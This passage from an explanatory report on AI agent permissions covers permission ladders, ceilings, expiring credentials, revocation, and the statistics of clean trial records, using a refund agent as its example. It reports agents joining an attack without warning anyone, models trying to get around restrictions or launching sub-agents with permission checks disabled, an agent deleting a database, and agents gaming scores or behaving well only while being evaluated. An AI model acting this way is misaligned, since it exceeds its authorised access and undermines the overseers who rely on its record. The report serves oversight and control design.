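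Operators also can't count on agents to report one another. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join. But METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents tried to warn a person, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case.

Agents that can't finish their task need the closest attention. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to use the board. A developer should therefore deliberately include some impossible tasks, give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck, and see whether the agent uses it. Capping the length of each run would also give a stuck agent less time to look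 for a way out.

The refund company can apply this on a small scale by putting a fake credential for the live payment system in the sandbox, where no test task requires it. Any attempt to use the credential should trigger an alarm and stop the run. The company should first use the credential itself to check that the alarm works. If the agent later uses it, the company should keep the agent out of live systems until it knows why, even if every test refund was correct.

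## Raising, lowering and withdrawing permissions

Once an agent works on live systems, its operator has to decide how much it may do without asking. A permission ladder is a series of permission levels with rules for moving between them. The rules determine which part of the agent's work moves up a level, what evidence is needed, who approves the move and what returns the agent to a lower level.

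### The human role at each level

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by what the agent's user does.

| Level | User's role | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Operator**: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk handles the refund and asks the agent to find the order |
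| 2 | **Collaborator**: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent divide the day's refunds |
| 3 | **Consultant**: gives advice while the agent leads | The agent asks the clerk how to treat an unusual complaint |
| 4 | **Approver**: responds only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | A manager approves refunds above $1,000 |
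| 5 | **Observer**: can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing else | The manager reads the log |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can require an excellent agent to ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unsupervised if it only does arithmetic. A company whose agent handles refunds therefore has to decide which tools and accounts the agent can reach and how closely people supervise it.

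Two permission levels can also differ less in risk than they appear to. An agent that needs only one easy approval to do something dangerous poses a similar risk to one that needs none.

### Promoting one skill at a time

The refund agent may handle single refunds well and payout files badly, so a promotion should cover one skill or class of action, not the whole agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a ladder that works this way. Each skill is in one of four states:

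| State | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch people work, without producing anything | The work itself |
| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Review every draft |
| Draft | Prepare outputs for real use | Approve each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone, under continuous monitoring | Step in for exceptions |

A person can move a skill from observation to the sandbox after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. A skill moves up only if

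ρ(now) < ρ(three batches ago), ρ(now) ≤ τ, and a person authorises it

where τ is a fixed threshold. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs in the batch must also reach an acceptable score.

Suppose a batch is 50 refunds and τ is 4%. If staff correct 6, 5, 3 and 2 refunds in four successive batches, the rate falls from 12% to 4%, and a manager may promote the skill. But if staff never correct anything, the rule blocks promotion because the rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady 2% error rate would pass about one check in three by chance. Requiring a rate "no higher than" the earlier one would at least let the flawless agent through.

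Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped looking. They recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and correct 4% of the agent's work, the agent probably gets about 10% wrong.

The rate is even less reliable in the autonomous state, because people then correct only the mistakes they happen to see. It falls even if the agent's work gets no better, and the system also uses it to decide on demotions. The company should therefore keep checking a random sample of the autonomous refunds and calculate the rate from those.

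Weber and Taneja tested only the part of their system that measures and improves the quality of outputs. They used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 once the system had learned a professional's methods. No skill moved up or down the ladder during the test, so the promotion and demotion rules are still only a proposal.

### AWS's four tiers

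AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes how to build a system of permission tiers from existing cloud services. Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions, and the score determines its tier.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
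| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, which people audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up a tier, it must score at least five points above the next tier's minimum for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down only when its score drops to its current tier's minimum. This gap keeps an agent whose score wavers around 71 from moving back and forth between tiers.

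Accuracy makes up 25% of an agent's overall score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. An agent with 60 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 92, which is within the top tier's range. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it. The level of this minimum matters a lot. If people reject 30% of an agent's proposals, the system limits its safety score to 70, but the agent could still score 94 overall and, with a safety minimum of 65, keep full access.

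A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The gateway checks every call, refuses anything that no rule permits, and hides tools that the agent's tier doesn't allow. A rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it, so the system can demote an agent by adding a single rule. An operator can stop all tool calls the same way, typically within seconds.

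The main weakness is that the score covers the whole agent. If the refund agent's last 50 actions were 48 order lookups and two refunds, the score mostly reflects lookups, yet a promotion would also widen its other permissions. If 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, about two-thirds of 50-action windows would contain no irreversible action.

AWS doesn't mention a human signature for promotions and reports no trial of its design. Feng and colleagues likewise only sketch how to test which level an agent operates at. All three ladders are reasonable, but none comes with evidence that its rules promote the right agents.

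### Why demotion should be automatic and promotion should not

Weber and Taneja's system and AWS's both demote agents automatically, mainly because people are slow to respond. If a manager takes four hours to confirm a demotion, a refund agent with the token bucket described earlier can issue up to 34 more refunds, worth $6,800 in total.

Needlessly demoting an agent also costs far less than promoting an unfit one. Suppose a needless demotion costs $300 in staff time, because people have to approve refunds until someone restores the agent's permissions. If leaving a faulty agent's permissions in place would lose $6,800, demoting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 4%. Now suppose that letting the agent submit payout files a week sooner would save $300, but an unfit agent would lose $500,000. The company should then promote the agent only if the chance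 that it is unfit is below 0.06%.

A person can also ask whether the company needs the agent to have a permission at all, which no score measures. Whoever is responsible for the payments should sign the approval, not the team that built the agent. The approval should list the skill, the version of the agent and the date the permission ends.

AWS's system automatically demotes an agent when it detects injected instructions, partly by matching known phrases. A customer might therefore be able to get the refund agent demoted by putting such a phrase in an email, although this would only stop the agent's work and wouldn't move any money.

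A faulty update could cause twenty agents to be demoted at once. If the lower level requires approval for every refund, reviewers would have far more requests than they can handle, so after a mass demotion the agents should be read-only. If an agent is demoted partway through a refund, the money may have been sent but not recorded, so the agent or another program must still be able to write the record.

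### When an agent earns authority it will misuse

An agent's good record shows that it does its work well with its current permissions. But *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that competence is no evidence that the agent can resist an attacker's instructions. An agent with aims of its own might also behave well because people are deciding whether to give it more permissions. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions.

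The agent also produces much of the evidence. A coding agent may write the tests it then passes, and a refund agent may mark its own cases as resolved. Agents may take extreme measures to get a better score, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang accept that the evidence may be wrong and limit what it can affect. When users grant permissions, they also fix a ceiling, the most the agent may ever be permitted, whatever its record. Evidence can raise the agent's permissions up to the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself. The refund company might choose these:

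| Class of action | Level now | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Refunding up to $200 to the original card | A manager approves | Acts alone, within a rate limit |
| Refunding to a new account | Drafts only | A manager approves |
| Submitting a payout file | Drafts only | A manager approves |
| Changing its own permissions | Never | Never |

After a year of perfect drafts, the agent could start submitting payout files for approval, but it could never send one alone.

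A monitor outside the agent enforces the ceiling by allowing only the overlap (∩) between the proposed permissions and the ceiling:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

Zhang and Zhang's main theorem follows from a chain in which each set lies within the next (⊆):

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ ceiling

The chain holds only if the monitor checks every action that matters and has an upper bound on what each request could do. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor, and no sub-agent may have more authority than the agent that started it.

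A further proposition applies this to ladders. If no evidence can raise the limit, the agent stays below it even when an attacker controls all the evidence. If evidence can raise the limit step by step, and the agent can produce that evidence itself, the system guarantees only that the agent won't go above the highest step. In AWS's design, good scores can eventually lead to full access, so an agent on probation may be able to reach it unless the operator adds a permanent limit. Zhang and Zhang do not object to gradual promotion below a fixed limit.

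A promotion rule can guarantee more if it includes a condition that the agent can't meet by itself, such as an independent evaluation, a human signature or a calendar date. A one-month waiting period therefore helps somewhat even if nobody tests anything, because the agent can't make the month pass sooner, but the protection ends when the month does. A signature adds little if the person who signs relies on the agent's own account.

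### What the ceiling leaves unprotected

The agent can still do harm below the ceiling. If it can issue $200 refunds on its own under the same token bucket, it can send strangers $30,800 on the first day. A ceiling low enough to prevent this would also stop the agent from doing its job, so the company still needs a cap and a hold. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing a ceiling.

Permitted actions can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read payment records and send emails can leak the records by email, even though neither action exceeds its permission ceiling.

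The monitor may also lack information about what a request will do. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, an agent is allowed to run tests on its own computer but has no network access. Someone then adds a network tool, but the monitor does not register the change. The agent runs the tests and sends their output to an outside server, while the monitor detects only a permitted test. The agent can repeat this without limit.

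The paper's results are mathematical proofs. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often real agents outgrow their permissions or how much work the scheme would create for users.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a ceiling that also forbids an agent to combine three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data or make changes externally. Once an agent has read both untrusted input and sensitive data, it can't publish anything later in the session, even after giving up its read access, because what it read may still be in its context.

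The refund agent's ordinary job involves all three, because the agent reads customers' emails, looks up their payments and sends money. The company could divide the work between two agents. One would read the emails and fill in a form with only an order number and an amount. The other, which never sees the emails, would check the order and issue the refund.

### When probation must restart

A permission is a decision about a particular agent in a particular situation, and both can change. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a permission out of date. The responses below adapt their advice to the refund agent.

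| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The provider releases a new model | Start a new probation for every skill |
| Tools and credentials | The agent gains a tool for sending email | Start a new probation for the skills that can use the tool |
| Delegation | The agent begins to use a sub-agent for complaints | Give the sub-agent its own probation and narrower permissions |
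| The phase of the task | The agent goes from drafting payout files to submitting them | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
| Trusted content | The agent saves a claim from a customer's email as a rule | Have a person review the rule before the agent acts on it |
| The safeguards | Someone switches off the log | Suspend the permission until a person has restored the log |

A change of phase is easy to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. When a coding agent finishes testing and starts publishing, it has the same model, memory and tools, but its mistakes now reach other people. A system that checks only for new tools would miss this change. Suspending the permission after any change would catch it but constantly interrupt harmless work.

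Zhang and Zhang's solution is to list in advance the changes that leave a permission in force. Any other change suspends the permission, even if it gives the agent no new abilities. For example, switching to a model from a different provider suspends the permission because the user did not approve that model.

Feng and colleagues propose something similar for certificates from an outside body, such as a government institute. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. Developers would have to renew the certificate after a change to any of these, with a faster procedure for minor changes. AWS's system tests each new version of an agent's prompt, settings or tool definitions before release, and blocks the release if the agent makes a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test. But AWS doesn't mention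 returning the new version to probation. The tests also run only when the operator changes something, so they would miss an unannounced change to the model by its provider.

Memory is the hardest case, because it may change with every task. Zhang and Zhang distinguish content that the agent uses for one answer from content that it keeps and reuses. The refund agent can discard a customer's story after closing the case. But if it saves the lesson that "customers of this shop don't need receipts", that lesson affects later refunds. The company could store such lessons separately and have a person approve each one, or clear the memory after every case.

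In the earlier example, observing 100 refunds took 17 days when the agent handled a quarter of them. A company that changes the agent's instructions every two weeks and restarts probation each time will never finish it. The company can instead combine small changes into one release every two or three months, or it can replay old cases after a minor change and restart the full probation only for new models and new powers.

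### Credentials that expire

A demotion requires a person or a program to notice a problem, but a credential that lasts an hour stops working after an hour regardless. When permissions don't expire, unused ones pile up. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

The scope of a credential matters as much as its lifetime. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent summarising the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, and only for that project. With an older, broad type of GitHub token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. GitHub also offers tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named projects and permissions.

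In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, an agent permanently holds only a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time. More powerful permissions expire sooner. Each has a weight, w, and the agent can keep it for at most 60/w minutes. With illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, the agent can read for an hour, write for 20 minutes and administer for just under seven.

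Short lifetimes are most useful against stolen or forgotten credentials. Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. If the token that the PocketOS agent found in an old file had been short-lived, it would probably have expired already. Short lifetimes do much less against the agent itself if the system renews its credential automatically. The system should renew the credential only if the task is still open and the agent still has the same permission level.

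### Authority-time

Parkinson and colleagues also propose a measure of how much extra power an agent holds and for how long, which they call authority-time. For each permission beyond the permanent ones, it multiplies the weight w by the minutes t for which the agent holds it, and then adds up the results:

authority-time = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a program that fails to build. It borrows read access to find the fault, adds write access after six minutes, and gives up both six minutes later. Its authority-time is 1 × 12 + 3 × 6 = 30. If it had taken both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the figure would have been 80.

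A budget can limit authority-time just as a token bucket limits actions. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and gains five a minute, so the agent can use at most 900 units in an hour unless the owner approves more. That is enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour. Each permission uses more units when the agent comes close to a forbidden combination or has made many recent requests. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws every permission the agent has borrowed.

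Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack in which hidden instructions make an agent request access to one private project after another and then try to publish the code. The budget stops the agent at eight projects and ends its access after 11 to 18 minutes, but the ceiling on combinations, not the budget, prevents publication. The simulation uses numbers chosen to show how the scheme behaves, so it isn't evidence that the scheme works.

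As Parkinson and colleagues note, the budget limits exposure but not harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and holding even the highest-weighted permission for that long adds only 1.35 units of authority-time. The measure is more useful for comparing two ways of doing the same task, or for finding agents that hold permissions they don't use. An action that can destroy a database in seconds needs approval each time or must be placed above the ceiling.

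Agents could also see the limits that come with each permission before choosing a tool, and could give up permissions they no longer need. Whether they would do so is an open question, but the system that issues the credentials enforces the limits either way.

### Microsoft's controls for narrowing access during a task

In October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that can reduce an agent's access while it works. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents them as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously. Abdo is the Microsoft vice president responsible for identity and network access.

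EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) summarises the three parts of Microsoft's plan:

- **Dynamic Permissions** ties an agent's access to its task and the time the task needs. The agent can't receive any authority that the employee responsible for it lacks.
- **Dynamic Agent Risk** continually assesses the agent's activity, along with signals from devices, networks and data.
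- **Dynamic Conditional Access** uses that assessment to narrow the agent's access or require human approval.

An agent that has read something suspicious might lose permission to change data but keep permission to read it. At the highest risk levels, the company could isolate or stop the agent. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise describes how the company grants access for each task and tightens it as the risk rises.

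Narrowing an agent's access is less disruptive than stopping it, so a company can do it on weaker evidence. But an agent that can still read may be able to leak what it reads, for example by putting it in a web address. When an agent loses write access because of a suspicious document, it should usually also lose the ability to send anything out.

The product was far behind the plan in November. Bradley tried an early version in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing identities and access, and describes it in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (2026). This version didn't support many resource types, and for some applications it reported only that it couldn't check them. Bradley expects hardly anyone to adopt it in its current form.

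The preview does let administrators list pairs of roles that no identity may hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. This is an old safeguard against employee fraud. The refund company could use it to stop the agent that adds new payees from also paying them.

### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking a credential doesn't cut off access everywhere at once. The change takes time to reach every system, some programs store earlier access decisions, and requests already under way may finish. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want developers to measure this delay. If revocation takes two minutes to reach the payment system, an agent without a rate limit that issues one $200 refund a second can issue another 120, worth $24,000 in total.

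An agent's permissions can change while its actions wait in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose permissions have a version number. The agent places an order under version 41. Before another program sends the order to the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number changes to 42. A program that treats the order as already approved would still send it. In Shajari's design, the last checkpoint before the broker compares the two numbers, rejects the order and requires a new authorisation.

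The version number catches cases that a simpler check would miss. Suppose the refund agent submits a payout file at 11 a.m., loses its permission at noon because of a fault, and gets it back at 3 p.m. after a repair. At 5 p.m., a program that checks only whether the agent has permission would send the faulty file, while one that compares version numbers would reject it. However, any change in the agent's authority, including a promotion, makes the queued work out of date, so someone has to reauthorise the harmless files too.

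Shajari tested the design in a simulated trading system, where a gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. This is evidence that one implementation in one field follows its own rules. The protection depends on where the last check takes place. If the permission changes between the check and the trade, the order may still go through. An outside bank that has already received a payout file won't check the company's version number, so the company has to cancel the file with the bank.

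Work can also outlast a permission through sub-agents, since an agent may have started several, each with its own credential, before its operator demoted it. In AWS's design, an action that passes through several agents gets the lowest tier of any of them. An agent on probation therefore can't gain power by asking a trusted agent for help, and demoting an agent also restricts what its sub-agents do on its behalf. Parkinson and colleagues make sub-agents share their parent's budget and restrictions, so an agent can't get a larger budget by starting more of them.

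These rules work only if the system records which agent started which. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for example, occasionally started other agents with their permission checks switched off. A sub-agent's credential should therefore come from the same system that issued its parent's, cover only the delegated part of the task, and expire no later than the parent's. Zhang and Zhang do not solve the case in which an agent creates modified successors that inherit its memory and skills. An operator who withdraws the original agent's permissions then has to decide whether a successor is still the same agent, and find every copy.

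## What a clean trial record proves

A probation often ends with no failures on record. The value of that record depends on how many relevant actions it covers and how closely they resemble the agent's later work.

### The rule of three

Suppose the refund agent gets each refund wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened with the others. The chance that n refunds in a row are all correct is then

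(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open, known as the 95% upper bound, is therefore about

p = 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They recommend it for n above 30. For shorter records, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

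After 300 clean refunds, the agent may still get 1% of refunds wrong, which would mean two wrong refunds a day at 200 refunds a day. But 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can cause problems in later calculations. For example, if the company had 300 clean payout files and put 1% into the earlier formula for the cheapest hold, it would get 18.4 hours, twice the answer for a rate of 0.1%.

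The same formula gives the number of refunds needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once:

| True failure rate | Refunds needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 4 years |

A company with only 40 refunds a day would need more than two years for the third row.

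### Counting actions instead of days

Probation should end after a set number of relevant actions, such as 300 refunds to new accounts, rather than on a set date. In a month, an agent might look up thousands of orders but prepare only four payout files. Even if all four are correct, the exact upper bound on the failure rate for payout files is 53%. A minimum period is still useful for catching failures that take time to surface, such as those that customers report in complaints.

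In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, the model tried to get around restrictions in at most 0.01% of responses. At that rate, a tester would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour by earlier versions appeared in under 0.0002% of responses, so a tester would need at least 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing it.

Anthropic's automated audit runs 2,300 sessions for each model. If a behaviour occurred in one ordinary session in 10,000, a sample of 2,300 ordinary sessions would have only a 21% chance of including it. The audit should be more likely to catch the behaviour, because many of its scenarios give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Still, the 21% figure helps explain how a 24-hour test window could miss the worst behaviour.

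Rare failures add up once an agent is at work. If the refund agent writes five responses for each of 200 refunds a day, a behaviour that appears in 0.01% of responses will occur about once every ten days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where a model may seem safe in a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

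### When the trial does find a failure

One failure needn't end a trial, but it makes the trial longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the testing of AI control systems, calculates how many runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the refund agent, showing a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 refunds with no failures, 475 with one and 630 with two.

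The company has to choose one of these plans in advance. Suppose instead that it promotes the agent after 300 correct refunds in a row and restarts the count after each failure. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has only a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but it can keep trying indefinitely. On average, it will pass after about 1,900 refunds, or ten days' work, without having improved.

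A developer can often repair a known fault or prepare for its return, so failures nobody has seen yet may matter more. A method from 1953, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 test refunds produced six kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimated chance that the next refund fails in a new way is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

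The standard version assumes a fixed number of trials. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than an ordinary Good–Turing bound. The basic version requires that someone recognise every failure and that the test tasks come from the same mix as the live ones, but the paper offers extensions for cases where these conditions don't hold.

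### Promotion thresholds without evidence

Some systems let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten successes can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They also proposed the apprentice ladder, and their company makes a competing control, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They would base the number of approvals on the failure rate the operator will tolerate, which they find requires 3 to 15 times as much evidence.

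Another suggested threshold is that reviewers accept 95% of the agent's proposals without changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) traces this number to one practitioner's article, which reports no measurement to support it.

The percentage is also ambiguous without a sample size. An agent reaches 95% with 19 unmodified approvals out of 20 or with 950 out of 1,000, but the true modification rate could be as high as 22% in the first case and only about 6% in the second. Even if the true rate is exactly 5%, staff who handle 200 refunds a day have been correcting ten of them, and nobody will make those corrections once the agent acts alone.

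Jarmak recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many observations are needed to detect a difference large enough to change the decision. Suppose the refund company's staff get 1% of refunds wrong, and the company would promote an agent that does equally well but not one that gets 2% wrong. If it checks 1,000 refunds and promotes the agent only if at most 12 are wrong, the worse agent passes about 4% of the time and the better one about 79%. Ten clean approvals would barely distinguish the two agents, because the worse one would get all ten right 82% of the time and the better one 90%.

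The company also has to decide what counts as a failure. If a reviewer corrects which customers each database query covers and then approves it, the agent has a 100% approval rate even though every query it wrote was wrong. Jarmak therefore wants records to include modifications, rejections and expired requests, and to link each approval to its later outcome. If unmodified approvals and reversals are both rising, reviewers may be paying less attention.

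A company can also use its trial to choose between several release rules. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an organisation sets a maximum error rate for answers that the AI releases without review, and decides how confident it wants to be of meeting that limit. Experts then evaluate the pilot answers that each candidate rule would have released. Among the rules that meet the limit with the required confidence, the organisation chooses the one expected to automate the most work.

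### The classic limits of testing

This problem is much more severe in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take an average of ten billion hours of testing, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 computers running at once, it would still take 114 years.

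Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without a failure. After 300 clean refunds, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 will be clean too, and about a 1% chance that the next 30,000 will be. Someone who already has good reason to trust the system can expect better odds, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason rather than the trial.

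Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault they found in testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal the common faults first, leaving the rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to test for that is another long run without failures.

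Multiplying the agent's error rate by a checker's miss rate can get around these limits only if the checker catches the agent's mistakes as reliably as other mistakes. If the refund agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and an automated checker misses 1% of mistakes, multiplying gives one undetected wrong refund in 10,000. But if both misread the same unusual invoices, the checker might miss 30% of the agent's actual errors, and the rate would be 30 times as high. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The company should therefore test its checker on the agent's real mistakes.

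Testing a refund agent is still useful despite these limits, because the agent doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as a flight computer. Even for critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever proposed one numerical limit for all software. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now often whether the simulation and the judgement of each result can be trusted. A company can run 30,000 simulated refunds overnight, but it also needs a reliable way to judge whether the agent handled each one correctly.

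### Assumptions behind the numbers

The rule of three covers only failures that someone would notice. If a checker detects a share c of failures, the bound rises to 3/(cn). With a language model that catches 55% of failures, as in Dubey's experiment, 300 apparently clean refunds are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.8%. With reviewers who catch 13.6%, like the testers who were shown a dangerous command, the bound is about 7%. Lengthening the trial does not help detect a kind of failure that nobody can recognise.

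The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the 300 refunds came from 30 spreadsheets with ten refunds each. If the agent's typical mistake is to read the wrong column, it gets all ten refunds in a spreadsheet right or all ten wrong, so the company has observed only 30 independent trials. With that record, the agent could still misread one spreadsheet in ten. Running the same test case 300 times has a similar effect, since it mostly measures how consistently the agent handles that case.

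Live work may also differ from the trial. If 5% of live refunds are in foreign currencies and the trial had none, an agent with 300 clean trial refunds could still get every foreign refund wrong and 1% of the others, for an overall failure rate of about 6%. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

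A trial record can stop applying when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. A trading agent may have passed a sound evaluation in a calm market. The results remain accurate, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone when prices become very volatile. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds could face the same problem in the week after a product recall, when many more customers ask for their money back and fraudsters submit false claims among the real ones.

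A model may also behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test, which would make a clean trial weaker evidence of its behaviour in live use.

Finally, a trial's results depend on the people in it as well as the agent. Jarmak notes that a record built up with a single reviewer reflects that reviewer and the agent together. An agent that seldom fails because an experienced clerk gives it clear instructions may do worse with a new clerk, even if its settings stay the same.

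### Learning more from each trial

The simplest way to improve the trial is to vary its tasks. The company can list the conditions that might matter, such as currency, refund size, customer type and missing records, and include each of them and the most likely combinations in the trial. This makes the tasks less dependent on one another and narrows the gap between the trial and live use. If the trial then has a larger share of difficult cases than normal work, the company should weight the results to match the live mix before estimating an overall failure rate.

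Creating faults deliberately can save far more time. Suppose the payment system times out during one refund in 1,000, and the agent pays twice after one time-out in ten. Double payments then affect one refund in 10,000, and an ordinary trial needs about 30,000 refunds to have a 95% chance of including a double payment. If testers cause the time-out themselves, they need about 30 refunds for the same chance.

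Testers can use monitoring to choose which faults to create. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for its task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. Testers can easily reproduce these conditions by withholding a credential or switching off a tool. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, replays the same faults for agents with different kinds of access. The results can show which failures occur with one kind of access but not another, which is a more direct comparison than overall failure rates would give.

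Such tests find only problems that somebody has thought of, and they don't measure how often those problems occur in practice. Researchers are also trying to produce examples of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this on efficiency and on how realistic and varied their examples are. No earlier training method has beaten a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by brute force and trains the model to produce more like them.

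Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures across more requests than they tested. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of requests increases, so they can extend the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The method is useful when most requests are harmless and a few are very likely to trigger the unwanted behaviour, but they can't use a trend from familiar requests to predict how the model will behave with a new tool.

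Near misses provide evidence of faults without the damage. In Mythos Preview's training, attempts to get around network restrictions were five times as common as successes. A tester would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a success, but only 6,000 for the same chance of seeing an attempt, successful or not. A refund company can record the payments that its limits blocked and those that staff cancelled during a hold. Each did little harm and may reveal a fault that will eventually get past the safeguards.

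When a safeguard prevents harm, it will also hide the underlying fault unless somebody records the near miss and looks for its cause. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) describes a Chicago hospital that lost its entire pharmacy database and could reconstruct patients' medication records only from paper printouts at the nurses' stations. The investigators described accidents as "signals sent from deep within the system" about its vulnerabilities. The hospital's recovery of the records was not evidence that the database was safe.

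Littlewood and Strigini warn that combining several kinds of evidence is usually only modestly better than relying on one. A developer's good reputation and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but rarely enough to replace the thousands of missing trials.

### Letting the potential loss set the sample

The number of trials should depend on what a failure would cost. Let L be the loss from one failure, and a the average loss per action that the company is willing to accept. The failure rate must then be below a/L, so the company needs about

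n = 3L/a

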